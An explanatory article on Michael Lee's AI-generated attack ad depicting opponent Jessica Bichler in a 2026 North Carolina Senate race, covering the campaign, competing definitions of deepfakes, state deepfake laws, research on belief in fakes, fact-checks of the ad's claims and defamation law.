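# Michael Lee's AI deepfake ad against Jessica Bichler in the 2026 North Carolina Senate race

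## The race and the ad

In late August 2026, the campaign committee of Michael Lee, a Republican state senator from Wilmington, North Carolina, released a video ad attacking his Democratic opponent, Jessica Bichler. Bichler owns a yoga studio, and the ad showed an AI-generated likeness of her leading a class and then twisting into a physically impossible pose while a narrator called her "bonkers". The ad included a joking notice that the clips were made with AI. North Carolina had no law restricting AI in campaign ads or requiring its disclosure. Bichler objected, and the two candidates argued publicly about the ad. She won the seat in November.

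The ad was a deepfake, which is AI-generated or AI-altered images, video or audio showing a real person doing or saying something they did not. It was also an attack ad, which mainly criticizes an opponent, and voters in Lee's district had seen many of those. Much of the argument that followed was about whether the AI pictures made this ad fundamentally different from other attack ads.

### The candidates and the district

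The North Carolina Senate, one of the legislature's two chambers, votes on the state budget, which funds public schools and Medicaid. Branch Politics' voter guide *North Carolina State Senator, District 7* lists Bichler and Lee as the only two candidates for the seat. For a voter put off by the ad, the only alternatives to voting for Lee were therefore to vote for Bichler or skip the race.

District 7 covers most of New Hanover County, on the state's southeastern coast. It leaves out a "notch" in downtown Wilmington, which *Sunday Edition*, the weekly newsletter of Wilmington's public radio station, WHQR, calls gerrymandered. Almost half of the county's voters are registered as unaffiliated. WHQR thought Lee's ad was unlikely to cost him Republicans or win him Democrats, but could lose him unaffiliated voters who dislike negative advertising.

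Lee, an attorney, was the longtime incumbent and had beaten Democratic challengers in 2016, 2022 and 2024. Bichler teaches yoga and owns the studio Wilmington Yoga. According to her fundraising page on ActBlue, a donation platform many Democrats use, she decided to run because of her grandmother's stories of being trapped in Nazi-controlled Austria and a fear that democratic institutions were eroding. The page also mentions environmental problems she had lived with in several states.

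Bichler entered the race through a candidate recruitment program run by Vote Save America, a progressive political group. She heard about the program on *Strict Scrutiny*, a podcast about the Supreme Court, and filled out an online form. The podcast's co-host Kate Shaw told this story on air on 16 February 2026 and asked listeners to support Bichler. Lee's ad cited the episode six months later.

### Earlier campaigns

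District 7 had seen harsh advertising before. In 2016 Lee defeated the Democrat Andrew Barnhill after a campaign so negative that, according to WHQR, it frustrated both men. The state Republican Party paid for the ads on Lee's side. Lee told the *StarNews*, a Wilmington newspaper, that he had not authorised or approved them and had asked the party to stop.

WHQR (2022) reported that Lee and his challenger, Marcia Morgan, spent over $3 million between them on the 2022 race, much of it on aggressive ads, and that Lee went to court over Morgan's ads. According to Carolina Journal, Lee's Democratic opponent in 2024, the physician David Hill, had a lawyer send a cease-and-desist letter to Lee and the North Carolina Senate Majority Fund over mailers claiming that Hill "strongly supports sex change surgery for kids". Hill's lawyer called the mailers false and misleading.

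By 2026, legal threats over advertising were nearly routine in this district, and Lee had both made and received them. Earlier disputes were about what the ads claimed and who was responsible for them. The 2026 ad drew a new kind of complaint, about images of events that had never happened.

### What the ad showed

The ad opens in a yoga class. Bichler's likeness, which never speaks, leads two other people through basic stretches while the narrator says that some liberals lean to the left and others stretch as far as "woke", but Bichler is "totally bonkers". The figure then curls one leg around her arm, "like a swizzle straw" in WHQR's description, and sways with an expression that the newsletter's writer took as an attempt to look bonkers. In another shot, she strikes a gong.

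While the figure sways, the ad makes two claims about the real Bichler. The first is that groups supporting her would "defund the police", let criminals go free and give free healthcare to immigrants who are in the country illegally. The ad's source for this is the American Friends Service Committee, a nonprofit that Quakers founded over a century ago. The second is that "socialists" had recruited her to run, for which the ad cites the 16 February episode of *Strict Scrutiny*. WHQR checked both claims and judged the first probably false and the second somewhat exaggerated.

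The ad's AI disclaimer keeps the comic tone: "You guessed it! AI was definitely used to generate these silly video clips." In 2023, Lee co-sponsored a bill to require such disclaimers, but it never became law.

The ad's pictures make Bichler look ridiculous, and the joke works even if viewers know the footage is fake. The claims about her backers are ordinary campaign material, with sources on screen, and they help Lee only if voters believe them. The disclaimer covers only the "silly video clips". A viewer could read it, understand that the yoga class was fake, and still believe that a group hostile to the police was behind Bichler's campaign.

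Attack ads usually show the opponent in greyscale pictures with ominous music and the sponsoring candidate in warm, bright colour, according to WHQR. Such ads use real photographs and footage. Lee's committee instead invented the scene and played it as slapstick.

The Committee to Elect Michael Lee sponsored and paid for the ad, with no funding from the state party or the Senate Republicans' caucus. Lee acknowledged to WHQR that he had approved it. He did not try to disown it, and could not have done so as he had with his party's ads in 2016.

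### How the committee made the pictures

Little is public about how the ad was made, though its disclaimer confirms that AI generated the clips. WHQR, which questioned Lee by email, did not report which tool the committee used, who operated it, what photographs or footage of Bichler went into it, or whether the narrator was a person. Bichler complained that Lee "decided to buy AI slop" (slop is a common insult for low-quality AI-made material) when he could have hired a local film crew. Her wording suggests that he bought the work from an outside supplier, but she gave no sign of knowing how it was done.

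In 2024 an AI-generated ad attacking Mark Robinson, then the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina, had graphics that WHQR called "horrible". The newsletter's writer found Bichler's likeness far better, and truer to her than any cartoon or doctored video. This is one viewer's judgement, though Bichler's own reaction to the moving figure is consistent with it.

Bichler told WHQR that before the video, she had noticed AI images in campaign mailers and "honestly wasn't sure" whether the person in them was supposed to be her. She did recognise herself in the video, and said that "seeing my likeness moving around like that on screen was disconcerting." WHQR did not describe the mailers further or say whether they carried an AI disclaimer. Her doubt about them matters because a picture works as someone's likeness only if people can recognise the person.

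### What the First Amendment protects

The First Amendment to the US Constitution leaves government very little power over what candidates and their supporters tell voters. John Coleman, a lawyer at the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, told WHQR that the amendment protects speech even when it is false, exaggerated, offensive or in poor taste. The most important limit in campaigns is defamation law, which lets a person sue over a false statement of fact that harms their reputation.

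The First Amendment restrains governments, so a candidate may demand that another candidate take down an ad, but a state agency that makes the same demand risks violating the amendment. In October 2024, Florida's health department sent cease-and-desist letters to at least two television stations and threatened criminal charges over an ad for an abortion-rights measure. A court then issued a restraining order. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker (2024) quotes the principle that a government cannot excuse censorship of political speech by declaring it false.

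### From August to November

The ad was circulating by about 23 August. The writer of WHQR's Sunday 6 September newsletter had received a link to it two weeks earlier, and messages from other people soon followed. Some were amused, some were outraged, and some thought the ad was at least a new move for Wilmington. By 28 August, the local television station WWAY had covered the dispute in *N.C. Senate candidates clash over controversial campaign ad* (Alonso, 2026).

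Bichler also sent Lee a cease-and-desist letter, which the local news site Port City Daily first reported. The exact date is unclear, but she probably sent it before the end of August, because Lee had told Port City Daily the week before WHQR's deadline that his team was "looking into it." Bichler said she had still received no reply in the first days of September.

Bichler said she sent the letter to address the "completely unfounded claims" linking her to the American Friends Service Committee, a group she said she had never heard of until she saw the ad. Her strongest language, however, was about the images. She called it "incredibly creepy" that Lee could make her body and voice do anything he chose. Existing law allows defamation suits over false claims of fact, but North Carolina had no statute under which she could object to the AI images as such.

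The candidates met at a forum in Wilmington on Thursday 3 September. Smelser (2026), in *N.C. Senate candidates Lee, Bichler clash over AI ad*, reported that they argued over the ad and also discussed data centers, transportation, state incentives for film production, and interbasin transfers, which move water from one river system to another. At least two of these subjects, data centers and film production, related directly to the ad. Bichler told WHQR that by using AI, Lee had chosen to support the data centers that power it over Wilmington's film workers. On that view, the ad was objectionable because it took work from film workers, even if nobody minded the yoga joke.

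Lee gave his fullest defence in a written statement to WHQR the day after the forum. The newsletter had held its piece for a week to get both candidates on the record. Lee said that the ad deceived no one and that the image of Bichler was plainly a caricature, too exaggerated for anyone to take as a record of events. WHQR's report two days later did not mention Lee withdrawing or changing the ad, and his statement did not suggest he was considering either.

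National coverage came later in September, which can make the ad look more recent than it was. On September 25, the Associated Press published *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026), an article on AI attack ads around the country. It tagged Bichler and Lee among its subjects, along with politicians from New York and Michigan. Goldin wrote that some of these ads were "more obviously fake than others". Lee's ad is among the more obvious fakes.

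Sheppard (2026) wrote in *The 5 Scariest Uses of AI in N.C. Politics This Election*, a 30 October article for the news site The Assembly, that people had spent the preceding months worrying about convincing fakes of the candidates. She judged that the AI content North Carolina got was "mostly weird, wild, or ham-handed".

Bichler defeated Lee on 3 November. The ad was still a topic the next day in WWAY's *Jessica Bichler discusses Senate District 7 victory* (Smelser, 2026).

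## What counts as a deepfake

In its broad sense, "deepfake" means any AI fabrication of a real person's conduct. In a narrower sense, the fabrication must also look real enough to fool people, or its maker must have meant it to. Lee's ad is a deepfake in the broad sense, because Bichler never taught that class or struck that pose. It is arguably not one in the narrow sense, because the pose is physically impossible and the ad carries an AI disclaimer.

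The difference matters because calling an ad a deepfake in the narrow sense accuses its maker of lying. Bichler told WHQR that the claims about her in Lee's ads were as truthful as "the deepfake he made", meaning completely false. Lee told the newsletter that nobody should use AI to make a voter believe a real person said or did something they never did, which describes a deepfake in the narrow sense, though he avoided the word. The candidates could have agreed on what the ad showed and still disagreed about whether it was dishonest.

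### Two definitions in circulation

Reference works tend to use the broad sense. *AI makes it harder to tell fact from fiction*, a voter guide from the Shorenstein Center at Harvard, defines deepfakes as audio or video altered to make real people appear to say or do things they did not. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019–Present* uses the term for media that AI has generated or manipulated to "realistically portray something that did not actually occur". Neither definition includes the maker's purpose. The word "realistically" in Ballotpedia's definition is ambiguous, because a video can look like camera footage and still show something no camera could have recorded.

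Groups and reporters worried about election lies often prefer the narrow sense. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that wants more state deepfake laws, keeps a list of them called the *Tracker*, which adds the aims of damaging a candidate's reputation and deceiving voters to the definition. WRAL, a Raleigh television station, described deepfakes as images and videos that use AI "to trick viewers into believing they're real".

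The narrow sense can exclude some fairly ordinary-looking pictures. In *Shapiro parodies and chatbot phone banks*, written for the news site Spotlight PA, Huangpu said that Pennsylvania candidates "aren't making deepfakes", which she defined as media "generated to appear real and misinform the public". The Republican Stacy Garrity's campaign for governor had posted an AI image of her opponent, Josh Shapiro, in front of the Hollywood sign, holding a placard for a 2028 presidential ticket with California's governor, Gavin Newsom. The scene is physically possible, but Huangpu classed the image as parody, and Garrity's campaign said it was clearly not a real photo.

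The same speaker often uses both senses. In 2023 Erin Maye Quade, the Minnesota state senator who wrote the state's election deepfake law, imagined putting the governor's face on the wrestler Jesse Ventura during a body slam. Scripps News' *Sharing some deepfake images could now mean prison time in this state* quotes her calling this a "deepfake" but "not the kind of deepfake we are trying to regulate", because people would know it never happened. Her example is close to Lee's ad, which also put a recognisable face on an absurd body.

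News coverage in 2026 was just as inconsistent. WHQR called Lee's ad a deepfake while agreeing that probably nobody thought it was real. Less than two months later, Sheppard reserved the word for convincing fakes. The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) applied it more broadly, including to an Alabama ad in which an AI raccoon claims to be a candidate's pet.

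Lawyers advising campaigns have practical reasons to use the broad sense. The law firm Wiley Rein told clients in *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026) that states generally permit deepfakes for satire and parody. That advice would make little sense if deepfakes were deceptive by definition.

The broad definition is also easier to apply. Anyone who knows that Bichler did not perform in the video can tell that it is a deepfake, without guessing at Lee's motives or viewers' reactions. The definition's drawback is that it puts a slapstick video of a yoga class in the same category as the 2024 robocall that used a fake Joe Biden voice to tell New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary.

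### Edits, re-enactments, cartoons and stock scenes

Campaigns misrepresented their opponents long before AI. WHQR listed common methods, such as choosing an unflattering photo, taking a remark out of context, or editing footage so that a politician seems to laugh at a memorial. These methods start from something that happened, and a reporter who finds the full recording can show what was left out. Lee's ad has no original recording to check against, because the class it shows never took place. Bichler and many of the people WHQR spoke to felt that inventing a scene was different in kind from distorting one. The distinction is less clear when someone uses AI to alter real footage so that a person appears to do something they didn't do, which the broad definition also counts as a deepfake.

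An actor's re-enactment also invents a scene, but it shows someone else's body. The Minnesota Legislature's *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election* makes this distinction by requiring that a deepfake depend substantially on "technical means" rather than on another person's ability to impersonate the subject. If Lee had hired a contortionist and dressed her as Bichler, the ad would not have met that definition, however good the imitation. WHQR's writer doubted that Lee's critics would have liked a re-enactment any better.

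Some makers of AI ads describe them as if they were re-enactments. A narrator in one Republican video of an AI-generated candidate calls it a "dramatic reading". The comparison is weak because viewers of an ordinary re-enactment can usually see that the performer is someone else, which they can't do when AI reproduces the candidate's own face and voice.

Drawn cartoons are the easiest to distinguish from deepfakes. The Maryland General Assembly's *Ch. 445* (2026), a law on identity fraud, covers fake images that are "indistinguishable from an actual and identifiable human being" and excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings. Lee called the image in his ad a caricature, which fits the pose, but a caricature can be made with a pencil or a video generator, and a lifelike one can also be a deepfake.

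Finally, AI can produce scenes with no real person in them. Santa Clara University's *AI Fuels a New Wave of Political Lies* criticises an ad from Andrew Cuomo's New York mayoral campaign that presented AI-generated people as supporters of his rival, Zohran Mamdani. In the PolitiFact report *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions*, Tuquero (2026) describes an ad in which two AI-generated women discuss the way a Texas Senate candidate talks. Such ads can mislead voters, but they do not fabricate any real person's conduct. The talking raccoon also belongs in this category, despite the Washington Examiner's headline.

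A real candidate in front of an invented background is harder to classify. The Washington Examiner reported that Jasmine Crockett, a Democrat running for the Senate in Texas, used AI in an ad to make her crowd look larger. Dale reports in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate* that her campaign would not say directly whether AI had made the image. If AI did make it, the ad showed Crockett addressing a crowd that was not there, which fits the broad definition even though the ad flattered its own candidate.

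It can also be unclear whether a picture shows a real person. In July 2026, lawyers for Marsha Blackburn, a US senator running for governor of Tennessee, objected to an AI ad in which a woman parties with drug company executives. The Nashville Scene described the woman only as "resembling Blackburn". But the ad's song named the senator, so viewers knew who the woman was meant to be. The narrator of Lee's video likewise named Bichler.

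### Lifelike people and believable events

When people call a deepfake "realistic", they may mean that the person looks lifelike or that the event seems believable. An ad can rank high on one of these scales and low on the other. The table shows roughly where five ads from 2024 and 2026 fall on each scale.

| Ad | How lifelike the person looks | How believable the event is |
|---|---|---|
| James Talarico reads his old posts (March 2026) | Very | Very: a candidate talks to the camera |
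| Graham Platner reads his old posts (2026) | Enough that some viewers may take it as real | Fairly: the posts are real, but he reads them shirtless |
| James Talarico sings a show tune (June 2026) | Very | Barely: possible, but very unlikely |
| Michael Lee's ad (August 2026) | Very | Ordinary stretches, then an impossible pose |
| Mark Robinson television ad (2024) | Barely in the pictures, much more in the voice | Barely: severed heads fall from above |

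The first Talarico video is the most convincing of the five. The National Republican Senatorial Committee, the Republican Party's campaign organisation for US Senate races, released it on 11 March 2026 against Talarico, the Democratic nominee in Texas. For most of its 85 seconds, a lifelike Talarico faces the camera and reads from his own social media posts about race, religion and transgender issues. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, told CNN's Dale that the sound and picture were slightly out of sync but the video was otherwise "hyper-realistic". He did not think most people would immediately know it was fake.

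The posts were real, and a source familiar with the committee's thinking said it had only "visualized" Talarico's words. But between posts, the figure also praises its own writing with remarks such as "oh, I love this one too". Dale found no evidence that Talarico ever said these lines, and the source would not comment on them. Farid also objected to the figure reading the real posts aloud, because seeing a candidate speak the words "lands differently" from seeing them in print.

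The same committee used a similar method in an ad against Platner, a Democratic Senate candidate in Maine. Bangor Daily News (2026) reported that the ad shows an AI-generated Platner, shirtless, reading Reddit posts he wrote 10 to 15 years earlier and says he now regrets. Ron Schmidt, a political scientist at the University of Southern Maine, noted that the ad is presented as a re-enactment but thought viewers might still think the video and audio are real.

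The same argument arose earlier in North Carolina over an ad against the congressional candidate Bo Hines. WRAL reported that the ad, from a Republican primary opponent, showed an artificial Hines saying words that the real Hines had said to a newspaper reporter. Hines did not dispute the words, but his campaign called the portrayal defamatory and said it defrauded voters. All three ads are deepfakes under the broad definition, since none of the men performed those words on camera. Under the narrow definition, the answer depends on whether a false performance of true words misleads anyone. Huangpu, who uses the narrow definition, called the Talarico video a deepfake.

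In the song parody, the face is still lifelike but the event is much harder to believe. Citizens for Sanity, a conservative nonprofit, showed an AI-generated Talarico in a dress like Julie Andrews's in *The Sound of Music*, singing a version of "My Favorite Things" about transgender children. A viewer who didn't believe he gave this performance might still believe he held the views in the lyrics. Tuquero found that the song misstated Talarico's position, since he has said he opposes gender reassignment surgery for minors.

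What viewers know about a person also affects how believable an event seems. In October 2026 an ad in western North Carolina showed the Democratic congressional candidate Jamie Ager hosting a "drag queen barn dance". Bitzer (2026), in *AI, Political Attack Ads, and the Erosion of Trust*, traced the idea to a costume festival that Ager's farm hosted in 2019. The dance was invented, but a voter who had heard about the festival might well find it plausible.

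The 2024 ad against Robinson ranks low on both scales if judged only by its pictures. Todd Stiefel, a Raleigh millionaire, ran it through his satirical political action committee, Americans for Prosparody, as part of a $1 million television ad buy. INDY Week's *AI Mark Robinson Is Coming to a Television Near You* describes a figure with 14 fingers whose face seems to float above a motionless body, and who ends the ad by introducing itself as "AI Mark Robinson". The reporter wrote that, "unlike a deepfake", the figure did not pretend to be the real Robinson. In WFMY News 2's *'It should be used for the truth'*, Stiefel said he was parodying AI as well as the candidate, and the clumsy graphics suited that purpose.

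The voice, however, was good enough in INDY Week's judgment to make a passer-by wonder whether Robinson had really said those things when Stiefel played it from a billboard truck in Raleigh before this ad. He mostly had, but Stiefel mixed real quotations with satire. In an earlier round of ads, Stiefel had given the character a villain's moustache and the name "Mark Rottenson" to make the parody obvious. He dropped the costume because many people did not know what Robinson looked like. The more lifelike version made the joke easier to understand but was also easier to mistake for the real Robinson.

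Lee's ad pairs a lifelike face with an impossible pose, and his defence relies on the pose being impossible. That defence does not cover the opening stretches, which are roughly what the real Bichler does for a living. Those shots rank high on both scales, and a viewer who missed the disclaimer would have little reason to doubt them. Any false belief they created would be minor, though, because there is nothing discreditable about teaching a yoga class.

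### Three state definitions applied to the ad

Whether Lee's ad counts as a deepfake depends on the state definition applied, Minnesota's, Texas's or Maryland's, even leaving aside the other conditions and penalties in those states' laws.

Minnesota's definition covers material "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it depicts speech or conduct" that never took place. The impossible pose doesn't meet this definition, but the opening stretches might if they were shown alone and unlabelled.

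Lee's disclaimer would probably take the whole ad outside the Minnesota definition. *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026), a legal blog post from The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduces much of a February ruling by the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota. Kohls, a political commentator, had made an AI video of Kamala Harris and labelled it as both parody and digitally generated. The court held that his labelled videos "are not deep fakes under the statute". It also found that the law arguably did cover a post by Franson, a state legislator who had reshared the Harris video without a label. Whether the same footage counts as a deepfake could therefore depend on whether the person sharing it includes a label.

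Lee's notice called the clips "silly" and AI-made but did not use the word "parody", so it is close to Kohls's label but not identical. If someone reposted the ad without the notice, the twisted pose would still be unbelievable. A clip of the stretches alone could meet the definition, but a prosecutor would also have to show that whoever shared it intended to injure Bichler or influence the election.

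A small change in wording could reverse the result. The Minnesota Secretary of State's *Minnesota Law Regulating Election-Related Deep Fakes 2024* (2024), a plain-language summary of the law, describes deepfakes as media made with AI tools to "realistically impersonate someone without their consent or knowledge". Lee's ad arguably did that, because the face and figure were convincing regardless of what the body was doing. A court would apply the statute and not the summary, but the summary shows that even the state's own officials can confuse a believable event with a lifelike person. Lawyers for Kohls and Franson have argued that the statute itself is too vague, because whether a video seems "realistic" to a "reasonable person" is subjective and invites discriminatory enforcement (MediaPost, *Political Commentator, Lawmaker Press Challenge To Minnesota's 'Deep Fake' Ban*).

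The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 751*, passed in 2019, defines a deepfake as a video "created with the intent to deceive" that appears to show a real person doing something that "did not occur in reality". Lee's ad easily meets the second condition, but intent to deceive is much harder to prove because the committee behind it made the scene comic and told viewers that AI had made it. The ad therefore probably isn't a deepfake under Texas's definition, though for a different reason than under Minnesota's. A crude fake meant to fool people could meet Texas's definition but not Minnesota's. An earlier draft of the Texas bill covered only videos made with AI, but the final text has no such limit, so a deceptive conventional edit could also count.

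Maryland's definition comes closest to depending only on whether the person looks real. As amended by senators in February, the Maryland General Assembly's *Senate Bill 141* (2026) covers "a realistic but false depiction of a person" that an ordinary viewer would take for "an actual visual or audio representation" of them. The governor signed the bill in May after a conference committee of the two chambers agreed on a text, so the final wording may differ. Under the February version, the stretching shots have a good chance of qualifying because the figure looks like Bichler on camera. The contorted shots are harder to judge because a viewer might believe the face is hers but not the body. The disclaimer would make both sets of shots less likely to qualify.

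Maryland's February version exempted deepfakes that are satire or parody, so the state could have classed Lee's ad as a deepfake and still allowed it. Minnesota's definition would probably have excluded the ad. A bill pending in the North Carolina House used broader wording than either state's, and WHQR thought it would likely have covered the ad.

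## Whether the ad deceived anyone

WHQR asked Lee whether a campaign could ever go too far in using AI on an opponent. He replied that there was a line, that it "isn't about whether a computer was involved", and that the line was deception. He then argued that his own ad had not crossed it. His argument has four steps:

1. Using AI to depict an opponent is wrong only if it makes voters believe that a real person said or did something they did not.
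2. Nobody could believe that Bichler struck the pose in the ad, because no human body can bend that way.
3. The figure in the ad does not speak, so the ad puts no words in her mouth.
4. The ad was therefore fair.

Lee's conclusion depends on an AI image being unfair only if it deceives people, though he did not use the word "only". If an image can be unfair for another reason, an ad could be wrong even if it fooled nobody. Bichler thought there was another reason, since she objected to Lee using her likeness at all, regardless of how viewers understood it.

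Lee's rule about deception is fairly strict. The Republican video of James Talarico would break it. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) pointed out that Talarico's old posts were real but his reading of them was not. A viewer who thinks he read them aloud on camera believes he did something he never did.

Lee's rule is also narrow, because it covers only false beliefs that AI creates about what a person said or did. The factual claims in his ad are about who supports Bichler, and the narrator makes them. A narrator can mislead voters about that without any AI, and Lee's rule would not forbid it.

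### The pose, the silence and the mailers

Lee is right about the pose. The believable opening stretches would still break his rule if it is read literally, because Bichler never led that class, though a viewer's mistaken belief that she did could hardly hurt her.

He is also right that the figure is silent. Bichler told WHQR it was creepy that Lee felt comfortable "making my body and my voice do absolutely anything that he chooses". The part about her voice would be wrong as a description of this ad, but she was talking about what the technology lets Lee do, and a campaign that can animate her body could probably imitate her voice too. Her complaint is compatible with his statement if she is worried about the next ad.

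The ad's silence makes it less likely to mislead. The AI videos of Talarico, Graham Platner and Bo Hines drew complaints because the figures talked. But Lee's rule covers what a person "did" as well as what they said, so a silent video could still break it. A silent video of a candidate pocketing an envelope of cash, for example, would be far more deceptive than a talking cartoon.

The mailers in which Bichler was unsure she recognised herself are harder for Lee to defend, and his statement to WHQR defended only the video. If the picture looked little like her, it would not mislead people who know her. But most voters have never met their candidates for state senate. If a mailer about Bichler showed a woman in an ordinary pose, many of them would assume it was a photograph of Bichler.

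### Experiments on belief in deepfakes

Lee offered no evidence about how viewers reacted to the ad, and nobody seems to have surveyed them. The closest evidence comes from experiments with other videos.

In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), participants watched genuine and manipulated clips and judged which were real. They accepted the fake as real in 27% of roughly 12,500 judgments of fake clips. That rate ranged from about 8% in the easiest of four categories of video to about 32% in the hardest. In one set of clips the researchers had put together, participants identified fewer than half of the fakes. They also rejected between 2% and 28% of the genuine clips, depending on the category.

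Those figures provide little evidence about deepfakes in general, but they suggest that how often people are fooled depends heavily on the clip. A clip showing a body tied in a knot should be among the easiest to recognize as fake.

The best-known experiment on political deepfakes is by Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*. They worked with a professional actor and industry partners to make deepfakes of political scandals that never happened, then compared the videos with the same false stories told in text or audio. *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, an article from Washington University in St. Louis, where Lucas teaches, reports that the videos convinced over 40% of a representative sample of Americans and that text and audio were just as convincing. Gaskell, in *Are Deepfakes More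 Influential Than Other Forms Of Disinformation?*, puts the shares deceived at 42% for video, 44% for audio and 42% for text.

In a second task, Barari and colleagues asked the same participants to pick out deepfakes from a mix of real and fake news videos. The participants often confused the two. People with high digital literacy did significantly better, according to Gaskell, but people who knew more about politics did not. Older adults spotted the fakes as well as younger ones did, but false stories influenced them more.

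Viewers at home watch under different conditions from participants in a laboratory. In *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (2026), an instructor told participants beforehand that some of the 20 videos were AI-generated. *Synthetic Realities* (2026) played 36 clips without sound and asked whether each was real or AI-generated. Television viewers hear a narrator, and nobody warns them beforehand or asks them to judge whether the footage is real. Lee's disclaimer partly serves the same purpose as the instructor's warning, at least for viewers who read it.

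In *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), each participant classified 18 silent clips, half of them AI-generated, and said how sure they were and how likely they would be to share each one. Overconfidence in spotting AI video was associated with willingness to share. The clips were about health, the environment and entertainment, so the result may not apply to campaign ads. If it does, the people most likely to share a political fake would include some who wrongly think they can always recognise one.

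What people already think of a politician also affects what they believe. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined replies to a 2024 tweet containing an AI-made recording of Sudan's army chief, General al-Burhan, supposedly discussing an attack on civilians with a deputy. Of the commenters, 82.1% distrusted the tweet and 9.4% trusted it, but few had detected the AI. Most of the distrust came from people whose political views clashed with the tweet's story, and only about 10% of the comments gave the use of AI as a reason. Some commenters believed the recording and rejected only the interpretation that came with it. The commenters were not a random sample and the study was not an experiment, but its results suggest that disbelief does not necessarily show that people can recognise fakes.

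A deepfake can also leave viewers unsure without convincing them of anything. In *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate*, Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber (2025) noted that political deepfakes may cause distrust and confusion even if they are no more persuasive than false text. They described the evidence on persuasion as scarce. Bichler herself reacted to the mailers with this kind of confusion.

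This evidence mostly supports Lee on the twisted pose. The 42% figure comes from fabricated scandals that could have happened, and there is no reason to expect a similar figure for an event that viewers know is impossible. But the finding that false text and audio work as well as false video helps him less. A campaign can mislead people without a convincing picture, and the ad's narrator made two claims that Lee did want voters to believe.

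### The claim about the Quaker charity

The ad's first claim is that groups supporting Bichler would defund the police, "let criminals walk free" and give free healthcare to immigrants in the country illegally. The source on screen is "American Friends Service Committee, 2/26". WHQR's writer wondered how an ordinary viewer, who can't call both candidates, could use that reference.

The claim is true only if the groups both hold those views and support Bichler. The ad has some basis for what it says about their views. WHQR found that the strategic goals of the American Friends Service Committee (AFSC) include "the abolition of prisons, jails, and detention centers". An opponent could fairly object to that radical position, though "let criminals walk free" is a hostile way to describe it. The charity also offers migrants legal services and humanitarian relief, which is not the same as free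 healthcare. None of the goals WHQR quoted were about police budgets.

The evidence that the group supports Bichler is much weaker. When WHQR asked Lee for it, he sent a screenshot of what appeared to be a web search result. It showed the charity's name above a link to NGP VAN, a data platform that Democratic campaigns use, and a link to a launch party for Bichler at Wrightsville Beach Brewery on 27 January. The "2/26" in the ad seems to be the date of the search, which would mean the ad cited a web search rather than anything the charity had published.

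Bichler said the claim was completely false and suspected a glitch in the search results. That is plausible, because a search page can show an organisation's name next to an unrelated link. WHQR looked for any other contact between Bichler and the charity, including in her promotional materials and campaign finance records, and found none. US tax law also bars the charity, a 501(c)(3) nonprofit, from endorsing or opposing candidates, so openly supporting Bichler could have got it into trouble. Its national and North Carolina offices did not answer WHQR's repeated enquiries.

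WHQR emailed Lee twice to ask for further evidence of the claim, and he offered nothing beyond the screenshot. WHQR's writer called the claim flimsy at best and "probably false", and said that a campaign researcher should have kept researching it before using it.

Lee's campaign had defended a disputed citation in 2024, when David Hill sent a cease-and-desist letter over mailers about sex-change surgery. Campaign lawyer Craig Schauer replied that Hill had misread them. Carolina Journal reported that Schauer said the mailer cited Hill's blog post only as the source of a quotation about parents, not as proof that Hill supported surgery for minors. In 2026, Lee offered only the search result as support for the link to the charity, and he did not suggest that anyone had misread it.

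The narrator says that Bichler's supporters want to defund the police and leaves viewers to infer that she does too. But she told WHQR that she believes in "fully funding local law enforcement" and in giving the justice system the resources to keep criminals behind bars. She did not comment on immigration.

### "Recruited to run by socialists"

The ad's other claim has a real source, the *Strict Scrutiny* episode in which Kate Shaw described how Bichler had come to run. Crooked Media, a progressive company founded in 2017 by former aides and speechwriters to Barack Obama, bought the podcast in 2022. The company had also started Vote Save America, whose online form Bichler filled out. Vote Save America has since become an independent political action committee but remains close to Crooked Media.

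Campaign finance records show that Vote Save America, a national progressive group, gave Bichler's committee $6,800, the most the law allows. Lee's committee could have named that group when it told voters who was supporting her, but it named the AFSC instead.

The word "recruited" is roughly fair. Vote Save America runs a programme to get progressives to stand for office, and Bichler joined it. She approached the programme herself, but a candidate who answers an appeal for candidates has been recruited in an ordinary sense of the word. WHQR noted that the Democratic caucus in the state Senate also plays a part in the process.

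"Socialists" is harder to defend. WHQR asked Lee whether he was using the word loosely, as some conservatives do for much of what is left of centre, or linking Vote Save America to the Democratic Socialists of America. He did not answer. The newsletter said real socialists would probably dislike the pragmatic, big-tent politics of Crooked Media's shows, which sometimes criticise socialists. But a moderate voter who heard the word in passing might picture something more radical than a group founded by former Obama staffers.

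The two claims could therefore mislead voters in different ways. The AFSC claim names a supporter that Bichler probably never had, while the socialism claim puts an exaggerated label on a real one. Lee could have made both claims without the AI pictures, for example on a postcard.

### Defamation and actual malice

Bichler's main legal remedy for a false claim in the ad would have been a defamation suit. WRAL's *Hines' challenge raises question* cites Alex Baiocco of the Institute for Free Speech, who argues that state defamation laws could protect people from manipulated content better than deepfake-specific laws. Defamation laws apply regardless of the technology used to make a false statement.

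A plaintiff first has to identify a statement of fact, such as "Bichler took a bribe." In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the US Supreme Court held that calling a statement an opinion does not automatically protect it, but that it has to be provably false before anyone can be liable for it. Obvious exaggeration and insults such as "Bichler is bonkers" do not qualify.

Politicians also have to prove "actual malice", a legal term meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or showed reckless disregard for whether it was true, not that the speaker acted out of spite. The rule comes from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a case about a full-page advertisement that supporters of Martin Luther King had bought in the newspaper. The advertisement contained several factual errors about events in Montgomery, Alabama, and a city commissioner who oversaw the police sued and won $500,000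 from a jury. The Supreme Court threw out the award because it thought fear of being sued over honest mistakes would stop people from criticising officials. In 1971 it applied the same rule to candidates.

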